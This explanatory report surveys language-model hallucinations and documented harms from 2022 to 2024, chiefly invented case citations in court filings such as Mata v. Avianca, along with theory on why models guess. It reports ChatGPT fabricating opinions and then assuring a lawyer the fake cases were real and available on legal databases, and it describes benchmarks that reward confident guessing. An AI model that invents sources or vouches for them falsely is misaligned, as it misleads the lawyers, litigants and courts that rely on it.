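# Hallucination-related harms in healthcare, finance and legal services: documented incidents from 2022 to 2024

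## What a hallucination is and how an error becomes a harm

A hallucination is fluent output from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, that reads as if it were true but is false or not supported by its source. Between late 2022 and the end of 2024, false statements from these programs reached court filings, medical records, patients, taxpayers and investors. In some cases a judge or doctor later documented the damage, and in others someone caught the error before it caused harm. Much of the remaining evidence comes from researchers who looked for errors and found them without any client or patient getting hurt.

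The word "hallucination" is borrowed loosely from psychology. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it for plausible falsehoods and note that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". In professional work, it also matters whether a statement is supported by its source. If a program drafts the note of a medical visit and adds a drug that nobody mentioned, the note contains a hallucination even if the patient takes that drug.

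### How a model writes a false sentence

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece based on the text so far, picks a likely one, appends it and repeats the process. It does not consult a record of facts at any point in this loop. The probabilities come from pretraining, the stage in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across a huge collection of text. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that this text has no true or false labels and gives the model only examples of fluent language.

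A language model can learn anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling or closing brackets. A citation to a court case also follows a pattern: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page and a year. A model can reproduce this form almost without fail. But no pattern predicts which volume and page belong to which parties, and where the training text contained little about a case, the most likely continuation is still something that looks like a citation. OpenAI compares this to software that can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of labelled photographs, but cannot learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph.

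Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that models which predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper widens the argument by comparing two tasks. One is generating a valid statement. The other is sorting a pile that is half valid statements from the training data and half plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts as valid whatever the model rates as more probable than a fixed cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that the two error rates are tied together:

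error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model outputs statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. In the case of birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the fraction in the middle of the formula is also negligible. If the training text never mentioned a birthday, sorting can do no better than an error rate of one half, which the formula doubles to one. A model that outputs a date anyway will therefore nearly always be wrong.

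A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much a sample has missed from the share of observations that appear in it exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model is more likely to err on a birthday that appears only in an obituary than on Einstein's, which appears in many places. By the same reasoning, it should make fewer errors about a famous Supreme Court ruling than about an obscure trial-court one, though their worked example is birthdays, not case law.

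The result assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and models repeat some of them, so the minimum error rate should be higher in practice. Hallucinations can also come from weaknesses in the model, not only from rare facts, and a better model can remove those weaknesses. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps before answering, spells the word out and correctly answers "1".

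### Why guessing survives further training

After pretraining, developers train the model again to make it more useful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that many confident falsehoods survive this stage because of how the field scores its tests. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

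Results that OpenAI published for two of its models show this effect. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher by correct answers, but a person who intended to act on the answers would want gpt-5-thinking-mini because it gave far fewer wrong ones.

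The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the test itself. With a confidence threshold of 90%, for instance, a wrong answer would lose nine points, a right one would earn one, and "I don't know" would score zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made this case in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

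The first half of the argument is stronger than the second because it is a theorem, which holds wherever its assumptions do. The second half establishes which behaviour earns the best score. It is plausible, but a further step, that developers' pursuit of scores accounts for most of the hallucination people meet in practice, and OpenAI itself concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that puts part of the blame on evaluations used across the industry. Even so, the comparison of the two models is hard to dismiss.

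Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it has only a list of stored questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have little commercial value. The more practical remedy has been retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a document collection and the model answers from the results. Studies have found that this reduces hallucinations. But the incentive to guess remains when the search returns no clear answer. Legal research products that use this design still make errors, and researchers have measured how often.

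### Fabrication, misstatement, omission

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a court case, a quotation or a drug. For example, a lawyer might ask for a precedent on late delivery, and the model might supply *Harlow v. Pennine Freight*, with a year and a page number, though no court ever decided such a case. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, includes a real example. When asked what PGGB stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 gave, among other answers, "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", a body that does not exist.

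A misstatement of a source is an incorrect account of a real document. For example, a chatbot might cite a hospital leaflet by its correct title but give the limit as four tablets a day when the leaflet's limit is two.

An answer can mislead by omission without containing a false statement. For example, a saver asks whether she may take money out of a retirement account early. The chatbot correctly answers that she may and describes the form to fill in, but leaves out the tax penalty, which she needed to know about. Omissions belong in a separate count from hallucinations because a line-by-line fact check would not catch them. Kalai and colleagues set a similar boundary in their theory. They exclude the case where someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones, because the question and answer alone don't reveal the error.

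These errors differ in how hard they are to find. A search in a legal database exposes an invented case within a minute. Finding a misstatement requires opening the document and reading the relevant passage. Readers can notice an omission only if they already know the subject, and the people asking usually don't.

### From a false statement to a loss

A false sentence on a screen harms nobody by itself. Several things have to happen first, and most of the incidents from these years fit the same sequence:

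1. The model produces a false statement.
2. A person relies on it.
3. A check that should have caught it fails, or nobody carries it out.
4. Someone acts on the statement: files the brief, takes the tablets, submits the tax return.
5. Someone bears the loss.

Different people can fill these roles. In the hospital leaflet example, a nurse might read the chatbot's summary, a colleague might skip the second check, and the patient would take the tablets. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made invented precedents widely known, lawyers relied on the output and a client's claim was at stake. Most opportunities for prevention are at the third step. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would give another source, also enters at this step. A fluent paragraph with a correctly formatted reference looks as though someone has already checked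 it.

What an incident can prove depends on how far the error travelled along this sequence and who vouches for the account. A *documented harm* is a loss or injury that a court, a clinician or another named source traces at least partly to a model's error. The definition requires only a partial link because a patient who followed bad advice was usually already ill, and a lawyer who filed a false citation had a duty to read it. A *near miss* is an error that entered real use but that someone caught before any documented loss or injury, as when the pharmacist rings the ward about the four tablets. A *test finding* is an error that researchers or journalists found while checking a tool, with no affected client, patient or customer identified.

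Test findings are the weakest evidence of injury but often the best evidence of frequency, because a researcher who asks a tool 200 questions knows how many answers it gave. Incidents come without that total, so one invented case in a brief is consistent with lawyers getting ten good answers for each bad one, or a thousand. Even a test yields a usable hallucination rate, the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, only if the researcher states the task, the unit counted and the definition of an error.

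### Where the evidence comes from

Court orders are the most reliable source. A judge identifies the filing, lists the citations that do not exist and often records the lawyer's explanation. But judges write only about errors that somebody noticed, generally because an opponent or a law clerk searched for a case and could not find it. No court order records bad advice in a letter to a client or in a dispute that settles. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on hallucinated material has the same gap.

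Medical case reports, in which clinicians describe a single patient in a journal, cover symptoms and treatment in detail but tend to have weaker evidence about the chatbot. The doctor may know about the conversation only from the patient's memory, and without the exact question and answer, nobody can tell whether the model erred or the patient misread it. A clinician must also think to ask about chatbots and find time to publish, so an injury from 2024 may be reported a year or more later or not at all.

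Journalists quickly uncover what hospitals and companies would prefer to keep private. But they depend on people willing to talk, favour striking stories, and often cannot obtain the records that would settle what happened. A careless researcher may also count one incident ten times because ten outlets reported it.

Incident databases gather such reports in one place, which is convenient, but the number of entries should not be read as the number of harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* describes a study in which researchers from the University of Georgia and the University of Rome examined the personal finance advice of seven chatbots and found that recommendations varied with the user's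 race or gender. The entry mentions no customer who followed the advice and no financial loss. The monitor nonetheless classes the study as an "AI incident" on the ground of "realized harm", in a passage labelled "AI generated". By the definitions above, the study is a test finding, and it may not concern hallucination at all, since advice can be biased or inconsistent without being false.

### The systems of 2022 to 2024, and those of late 2026

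OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the public had access to it for only one month of that year, and few incidents from 2022 are documented. ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024. Google's Bard (renamed Gemini in 2024), Microsoft's Bing chatbot (later Copilot) and Anthropic's Claude were in use over the same period, and vendors in law, medicine and finance built products on models of this generation.

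These models already differed in how often they declined to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that, in tests without web access, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did so more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggests that the o1 models may use their longer intermediate reasoning to detect when they lack the answer.

Hallucination rates also vary widely among the models of late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 open questions in fields that include health, law and business, and reports how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)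 reported 59% for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

Artificial Analysis calls this a "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test, defines it as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a rate of 11%, so about 5% of all its responses were wrong (11% of the remaining 42%). Although Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on the test, with 79% correct, it gave wrong answers, rather than partial answers or refusals, to more than half of the remaining 21%. Its net score (right minus wrong) of 67 implies that about 12% of all its responses were wrong.

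The questions are also harder than everyday ones, because Artificial Analysis removed those that models had largely mastered. Even the 5% and the 12% therefore describe hard factual recall and are not direct estimates of how often a model would misreport a patient's notes or invent a case in a brief. The firm has at least moved its scoring in the direction Kalai and colleagues urged. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, correct answers on this test make up 10% of a model's overall index score, and a low rate of wrong guesses makes up another 5%.

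## Invented cases in court filings, 2023 to 2024

*Mata v. Avianca* is unusually well documented for a case of this kind. The lawyers handed over their exchanges with ChatGPT, the judge questioned them under oath, and his findings date nearly every step from the filing to the penalty. The invented cases were easy to expose, and the lawyers got into most of their trouble by continuing to defend the cases in the ten weeks after the first warning.

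### A claim that came too late

Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an overnight Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued in July 2020, and his lawyers later learned that the airline was in bankruptcy, which under American law automatically suspends lawsuits against the company. When Avianca emerged from bankruptcy, Mata dropped that suit and started a new one on 2 February 2022. But the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights, gives a passenger two years from arrival to sue, which in Mata's case ended in August 2021. On 13 January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late.

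Mata's lawyers needed a precedent to show that the bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the deadline. Judge P. Kevin Castel described their search in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Steven A. Schwartz of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman did the research. He had about 30 years of experience, all in state courts, and the firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

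His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy tolls the treaty's deadline, rather than asking whether it does. ChatGPT gave a general description and the conclusion he wanted, but no supporting cases. He then asked for cases with prompts such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and in Castel's words "the chatbot complied by making them up". A better answer would have been that there were no supporting cases, because the real decisions went the other way.

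Schwartz had no licence to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document and filed it on 1 March 2023. In the filing, made in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), LoDuca argued that the bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit and, separately, that New York's three-year limit for negligence claims applied. He declared under penalty of perjury that the contents were true, but he had read the document for "flow" and grammar without opening any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz had seen only the excerpts that ChatGPT generated. He testified that he had searched for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, though his answer did not make clear whether he searched before the March filing or only before a later one.

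### From the first warning to the penalty

Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not locate most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support the points Mata's side had cited them for. Their reply listed seven supposed decisions by name, in quotation marks. LoDuca forwarded it to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but, by his own account, assumed that the cases were unpublished or hard to get, and neither lawyer withdrew the filing that cited them.

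Castel then ran his own search, with the same result. On 11 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions and warned that he would dismiss the lawsuit if LoDuca failed to comply. He added a ninth decision the next day. LoDuca asked for an extension, saying he was on vacation. Schwartz was actually the one on vacation, and Castel found that LoDuca's lie helped to conceal who was doing the work.

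LoDuca filed an affidavit on 25 April that attached excerpts instead of full opinions. The affidavit said the excerpts were what an unnamed "online database" had made available, and it did not explain why LoDuca could not locate one of the cases. Schwartz had written the affidavit and taken it to LoDuca's office, twenty feet away, for his signature. Castel found no evidence that LoDuca asked Schwartz anything about it.

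On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions (penalties for misconduct in a case). The first admission that ChatGPT had generated the cases came on 25 May, along with screenshots from Schwartz in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. ChatGPT had replied that the cases were real and were available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. This reply could not verify *Varghese* because it came from the same process that had produced the case.

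At the hearing on 8 June, Schwartz conceded that ChatGPT had been his only source of legal argument, though he had earlier sworn that he used it to "supplement" his research. On 22 June, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 to the court rather than to Avianca, whose lawyers had not asked for their fees. He also made them send letters enclosing his order to Mata and to each real judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

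Schwartz and the firm hired lawyers of their own, who listed three of the fake decisions in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief. The lawyers noticed the error and corrected it themselves. Judge Castel called it an innocent mistake and used it to illustrate the harm a false citation can do once it exists.

### Inside the "Varghese" opinion

ChatGPT produced several pages of supposed opinion text, so *Varghese* shows how a fabrication is put together. Castel compared its details with real court records:

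| Detail in "Varghese" | What Castel found |
| --- | --- |
| Judges Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court | All three are real judges, but Higginbotham belongs to another court, the Fifth Circuit |
| Docket number 18-13694 | It belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Published at 925 F.3d 1339 | The citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, from the appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
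| Cites *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | No such case. *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* is at that page |
| Cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 | The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, on damages and under another citation. It did not discuss bankruptcy |
| Quotes *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 | The case and the citation are real, but the quoted words are not in it |

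The docket number, the volume and the page all exist. Only the links between them are false, as Kalai and colleagues' theory would predict.

The invented opinion is visibly inconsistent even without checking its citations. It opens with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. A few lines later, the plaintiff is Anish Varghese, who missed a flight from Bangkok to New York because the airline overbooked it. He files for one type of bankruptcy as a tactical response to losing in the lower court, but is later described as being in another type. The airline also goes bankrupt, in China. The text abruptly mentions arbitration, then stops without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". LoDuca signed the affidavit that included this text, and Castel observed that reading the opening passages would have been enough to expose it.

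Castel examined twelve citations within *Varghese*. He found that four were to cases that did not exist, and two attached a real case name to a false citation. The other six correctly cited real decisions, but those decisions either lacked the quoted words or did not support the point. ChatGPT had cited *Zicherman* inside *Varghese*, and LoDuca's filing then cited *Zicherman* as an authority. It was the ninth decision that Castel ordered LoDuca to produce, and the one he could not locate.

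The other opinions had similar faults. "Petersen v. Iran Air" confused Washington, D.C., with Washington state and cited itself as precedent. "Miller v. United Airlines" linked a real fatal crash in 1991 to a 1992 United bankruptcy, but Castel found no public record of that bankruptcy.

### Bad faith, and the judge's list of harms

An American federal judge who raises sanctions on his own initiative must find subjective bad faith. Under the case law that Castel applied, deliberately avoiding the truth can meet that standard, but carelessness does not. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" had the lawyers admitted what they had done after Avianca's reply or after his April orders. Schwartz knew that he could not find *Varghese*, understood that the court could not find it either, and filed the excerpts anyway. He first described his screenshots as proof that ChatGPT had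 reassured him, then as confirmation of a suspicion he already had. Castel held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith by signing the March filing without any inquiry.

Castel began his order with the harms that follow from fake opinions:

- The other side spends time and money exposing them.
- The court loses time that it owes to other cases.
- The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported.
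- The judges and courts named as authors may suffer in reputation, and so may a party whom a fake opinion credits with things it never did.
- People grow more cynical about lawyers and courts.
- A future litigant may defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is real.

*Mata* itself demonstrates the first two. The others are mostly risks, and Castel worded several of them that way.

Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, dismissed Mata's case on the same day as the sanctions order, in a separate opinion based on real precedent. In 1998 the federal appeals court for New York had read an almost identical deadline in an older treaty as a condition of the right to sue, and courts often hold that such a deadline cannot be paused. In 2014 a New York trial judge applied that reading to the Montreal Convention and rejected the same bankruptcy argument that Mata's lawyers made. Castel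 also rejected their argument that New York's three-year limit applied, relying on a 2021 decision.

Mata's deadline had passed 15 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nothing in either opinion suggests that he lost a winnable claim because of the invented cases. If his lawyers had done honest research, they would have found the 2014 decision and could have told him where he stood. Not getting that advice was a real harm to him, but a much smaller one than the case's notoriety might suggest.

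### Lawyers who lied and lawyers who did not

The distinction between a mistake and a cover-up also matters in two later cases. In Colorado, Zachariah Crabill used ChatGPT to find authorities for a motion in the spring of 2023. He discovered before the hearing that some were fictitious, but he did not withdraw the motion or tell the judge. When the judge questioned the citations, Crabill blamed a legal intern. He admitted the truth in an affidavit some days later.

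In *People v. Crabill*, Colorado's presiding disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day in November 2023. Crabill had to serve only 90 days of it if he completed probation. The Denver Gazette's *Disciplinary judge approves lawyer’s suspension for using ChatGPT to generate fake cases* reported that the state's chief regulator of attorneys knew of no earlier Colorado discipline decision involving AI. The suspension was for Crabill's conduct and did not settle whether genuine cases would have won his client's motion.

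Michael Cohen's lawyer also failed to check his citations, but he did not lie about it and was not fined. Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had pleaded guilty to tax and other offences and was on supervised release, a period of monitoring after prison. In November 2023 he asked the court to end it early. Furman (2024) recounted in *United States v. Cohen* that another lawyer, E. Danya Perry, had looked at a draft and suggested citing a few cases in which judges had granted such requests. Cohen got three from Google Bard and emailed them with summaries to his lawyer, David M. Schwartz (not the Schwartz of *Mata*). Schwartz thought they came from Perry, whose reputation he trusted, and put them in the motion without reading them. Cohen said he had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine", nearly the same phrase Steven Schwartz had used about ChatGPT.

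The prosecutors opposed the motion without noticing anything wrong. Perry then formally joined the case on Cohen's side, failed to verify the citations and disclosed this in a footnote. According to the judge's next order, as quoted in Techdirt's *Blame All Around* (2024), the database number in one citation belonged to a decision of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and another appeared to correspond to nothing. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued the three decisions had no record of any of them.

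Furman considered the lapse "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but he believed Schwartz's explanation and could not impose a sanction without finding bad faith. He did not sanction Cohen either. Cohen had been disbarred and was entitled to rely on his lawyer, and Furman thought it would have been irrational for him to plant cases he knew were fake. Furman denied the motion because Cohen had testified in October 2023 that he lied under oath when he pleaded guilty, which made him a poor candidate for leniency. Furman stated that the fake cases played no part in the ruling.

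The invented citations were also unnecessary, because judges do sometimes end supervised release early, and Perry cited many real examples in her own brief. This may be why neither Schwartz nor the prosecutors caught them. Avianca's lawyers had good reason to look up a case that threatened their best defence, but the other side has much less reason to check a citation for a point that nobody disputes.

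### Discipline, personal costs and a struck pleading

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit themselves discovered that a lawyer had cited a nonexistent case. Minhye Park had sued David Dennis Kim for medical malpractice and lost in the lower court for "persistent and knowing violation of court orders", as quoted in Justia's *Lawyer Facing Discipline After Using ChatGPT To Cite Non-Existent Case* (2024). On appeal, her lawyer, Jae S. Lee, filed a reply brief citing a New York decision, *Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Services*. The judges could not find it and ordered Lee to send a copy. She replied that she was "unable to furnish a copy of the decision" and admitted having used ChatGPT without verifying the result, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *An attempt to persuade a court or oppose an adversary*.

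The Second Circuit referred Lee to its disciplinary panel over one invented case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, the judges also ordered Lee to give Park a copy of the decision, and the court in *Mata* had likewise made sure that the client was told. Park's appeal failed because of the disobeyed orders, which predated ChatGPT, and not because of the invented case.

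*Zhang v. Chen* (2024) was a family dispute in British Columbia in which a father wanted his children to visit him in China. His lawyer, Chong Ke, cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented. The mother's lawyers asked for copies, could not find the cases themselves and sought costs from Ke personally. Justice Masuhara refused "special costs", a punitive award for reprehensible conduct, because he accepted that Ke had not meant to mislead anyone. He still held her personally liable for the extra work the false citations had caused, because the province's rules let a judge charge lawyers for costs they cause without reasonable excuse. The mother could therefore recover money, whereas Furman could order nothing in a similar situation because he had to find bad faith.

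The New York state courts have their own rule on frivolous conduct. In *Enterprise v. Shvo*, decided on 24 December 2024, the judge held that conduct involving AI-generated citations was frivolous and sanctionable. The judge identified the offence as "the attorney's failure to review the sources", quoting *Matter of Samuel*, a decision earlier that year by a Brooklyn court that handles estates. In *Samuel*, the consequences extended beyond the lawyer to the client, because the court struck the pleading that contained the citations. When a court strikes a pleading, the client loses every argument in it, sound or not, unless the court accepts a replacement.

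### Litigants without a lawyer

Self-represented litigants, people who conduct a case without a lawyer, have the least means of checking a citation, and they bear the penalty themselves. Jonathan Karlen represented himself when he appealed against a Missouri judgment that he owed Molly Kruse unpaid wages. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), the Missouri Court of Appeals found that 22 of the 24 cases in his brief were fictitious. Some had obvious placeholder names, such as *Smith v. ABC Corporation* and *Jones v. XYZ Company*. Five shared a name with a real Missouri case, which the judges attributed to "algorithmic serendipity", since a name as common as *Brown v. Smith* is bound to match a real case. The two genuine cases did not support him. He had also misdescribed statutes and court rules, one of them repealed in 2018.

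Karlen had not used the software himself. He said he had hired an online "consultant" who claimed to be a lawyer licensed in California, and had paid less than one per cent of what a lawyer would have charged. Neither he nor the judges named the tool. News From The States' *Missouri appeals court fines litigant after finding fake AI generated cases* reports that Kruse's lawyers discovered the fake cases.

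The judges dismissed Karlen's appeal on 13 February 2024 and ordered him to pay Kruse damages for a frivolous appeal. Sandberg Phoenix's *Lawyerless Appellant Takes a Bad Trip in Missouri* (2024) gives the amount as $10,000. The invented cases were only part of the reason. Karlen had also left his brief unsigned and never filed a required appendix, even after the court ordered it, which was enough by itself to justify dismissal. The judges also considered his appeal hopeless on the merits, because he had not properly answered Kruse's evidence in the trial court.

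News From The States reports that the trial court had awarded Kruse almost $73,000 on promissory notes, $145,872 in damages under a state law on unpaid wages and almost $92,000 in lawyers' fees, and that she had received none of it. She had to pay lawyers to answer a brief that relied largely on invented cases before she could continue trying to collect.

Felicity Harber, a British taxpayer, contested a penalty of a little over £3,000 for failing to notify the tax authority, HMRC, that she owed tax on a property sale. To show that she had a reasonable excuse, she gave the First-tier Tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won on similar grounds. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had provided them. Neither HMRC's representative nor the tribunal could find any of the nine decisions. In *Harber v HMRC* (December 2023), the tribunal concluded that an AI system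 such as ChatGPT had generated them, but it did not establish which system.

The tribunal accepted that Harber did not know the cases were false or how to check them, and it did not penalise her for citing them. Her appeal failed because she had no reasonable excuse on the facts, and the tribunal said the false cases had made no difference to the outcome. It rejected her suggestion that they hardly mattered because there must be real decisions like them. Citing *Mata*, it said that HMRC and the tribunal had wasted public money on the false cases while other taxpayers waited for a hearing.

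### An expert's invented articles

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, an expert witness cited invented academic articles. Minnesota had passed a law against deepfakes intended to influence elections, and Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, sued with a state legislator to block it. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help with drafting and had left notes to himself marking where citations should go. The model filled in citations to two articles that did not exist and listed the wrong authors for a third.

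The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered this in November 2024. Ellison's office replied that it had not known, and asked to file a corrected version. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused and excluded the declaration. She accepted that the errors were unintentional, but held that they had destroyed Hancock's credibility as a witness, including on the points he had got right.

Ellison's side therefore lost evidence it had wanted before the court, as a direct result of the hallucination. On the same day, however, Provinzino denied the motion to block the law, for reasons that did not depend on Hancock.

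### Time, money and what went further

The eight main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Tool | Who caught it | Who paid | Effect on the side that cited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mata* | ChatGPT | Opposing lawyers | Two lawyers and their firm, $5,000 | Claim dismissed, but as out of time |
| *Crabill* | ChatGPT | The lawyer, who hid it; then the judge questioned it | The lawyer, by suspension | Not established |
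| *Harber* | Not identified | HMRC and the tribunal | Nobody | None |
| *Cohen* | Google Bard | The client's second lawyer | Nobody | None |
| *Park* | ChatGPT | The judges | The lawyer, by disciplinary referral | None; the appeal failed over earlier breaches |
| *Kruse* | Not identified | Opposing lawyers | The litigant, $10,000 | Appeal dismissed, with other fatal defects |
| *Zhang* | ChatGPT | Opposing lawyers | The lawyer, in costs | Not established |
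| *Kohls* | GPT-4o | Opposing lawyers | Nobody | Expert evidence excluded; motion still won |

Opposing parties lost time and incurred legal costs. These losses are best documented in *Zhang* and *Kruse*, because in both cases the court found that an opponent had done needless work and ordered someone to pay for it, although the *Kruse* award covers the whole frivolous appeal and not only the invented citations. Avianca bore its own costs, and the public bore the costs in *Harber*.

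Some losses went beyond time and costs. Crabill could not practise for a while, Minnesota lost its expert, and the party in *Samuel* lost a pleading. None of these decisions describes a litigant who lost a winnable case because of invented authorities, or a judge who relied on one in a ruling. In *Mata*, *Park*, *Kruse*, *Cohen* and *Harber*, the side with the false citations was losing anyway. This may be because a chatbot is most likely to invent support for an argument that has none, and people with weak arguments have the most reason to keep asking it for more.

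That pattern may also come from how the errors surface. Opponents are eager to look up the cases cited in a weak argument. In *Cohen*, the false citations supported a point that everyone accepted, and the prosecutors did not notice them. They came to light only because Perry, a second lawyer on the same side, tried to verify them. If Perry had not joined the case, the judge might have denied the motion on the same grounds without anyone learning that three of the cases it cited did not exist.

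## How often legal AI tools invent or misstate the law

Researchers have to test legal AI tools to find out how often they are wrong, because the rate cannot be calculated from court records. Three groups have run such tests on American law.

### Direct questions about federal cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, which hold trials) and ran more than 800,000 queries. There were 14 kinds of question, in three groups:

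- **Easy:** whether a case exists, which court decided it, its citation and the author of the opinion.
- **Moderate:** whether the court affirmed or reversed, a quotation from the opinion, a case it cites and the year a later court overruled it.
- **Hard:** whether two cases agree, and a case's facts, procedural position, later history, main legal question and central holding (the rule it stands for).

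For nine of these, the researchers checked the model's answers against existing databases. For the other five, they asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its wording, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was false. This method misses mistakes that the model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time on the nine kinds of question with known answers. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in LLRX, an online journal for legal researchers, gives GPT-3.5's rate as 69%.

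Error rates varied widely around these averages. GPT-4 always named the right court for a Supreme Court case, because the citation in the question identifies the court. It named the wrong court for 49% of appeals cases and 83% of district court cases. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, it was wrong about 45% of the time, barely better than guessing. It contradicted itself about the central holding in 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals cases. Most of the models did much better on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, which is consistent with their erring most on facts that are rare in their training text.

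Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as "not a hallucination". They report that refusals were generally rare, but some results are hard to explain without them. GPT-3.5 gave almost no false quotations from district court cases when asked without examples, but every quotation it gave was false when the prompt began with a few sample questions and answers. The samples probably led the model to invent quotations where it would otherwise have refused to answer.

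### Questions with a false premise

Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises. Some asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and others asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it never overruled. GPT-4 answered as if the dissent were real in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and as if the overruling were real in 53% of cases. PaLM 2 made both errors nearly every time.

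Llama 2 almost never accepted the false premise, but often only because it denied that a real case or judge existed. These answers still counted as correct rejections of the premise.

People who are new to a subject often don't notice mistakes in their own questions, and people without a lawyer have nobody to point them out. A model's apparent confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether its answer is correct. Dahl and colleagues estimated confidence from how consistently a model repeated an answer, and found that all four models they tested were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's did.

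### How a tool that searches real cases can misstate them

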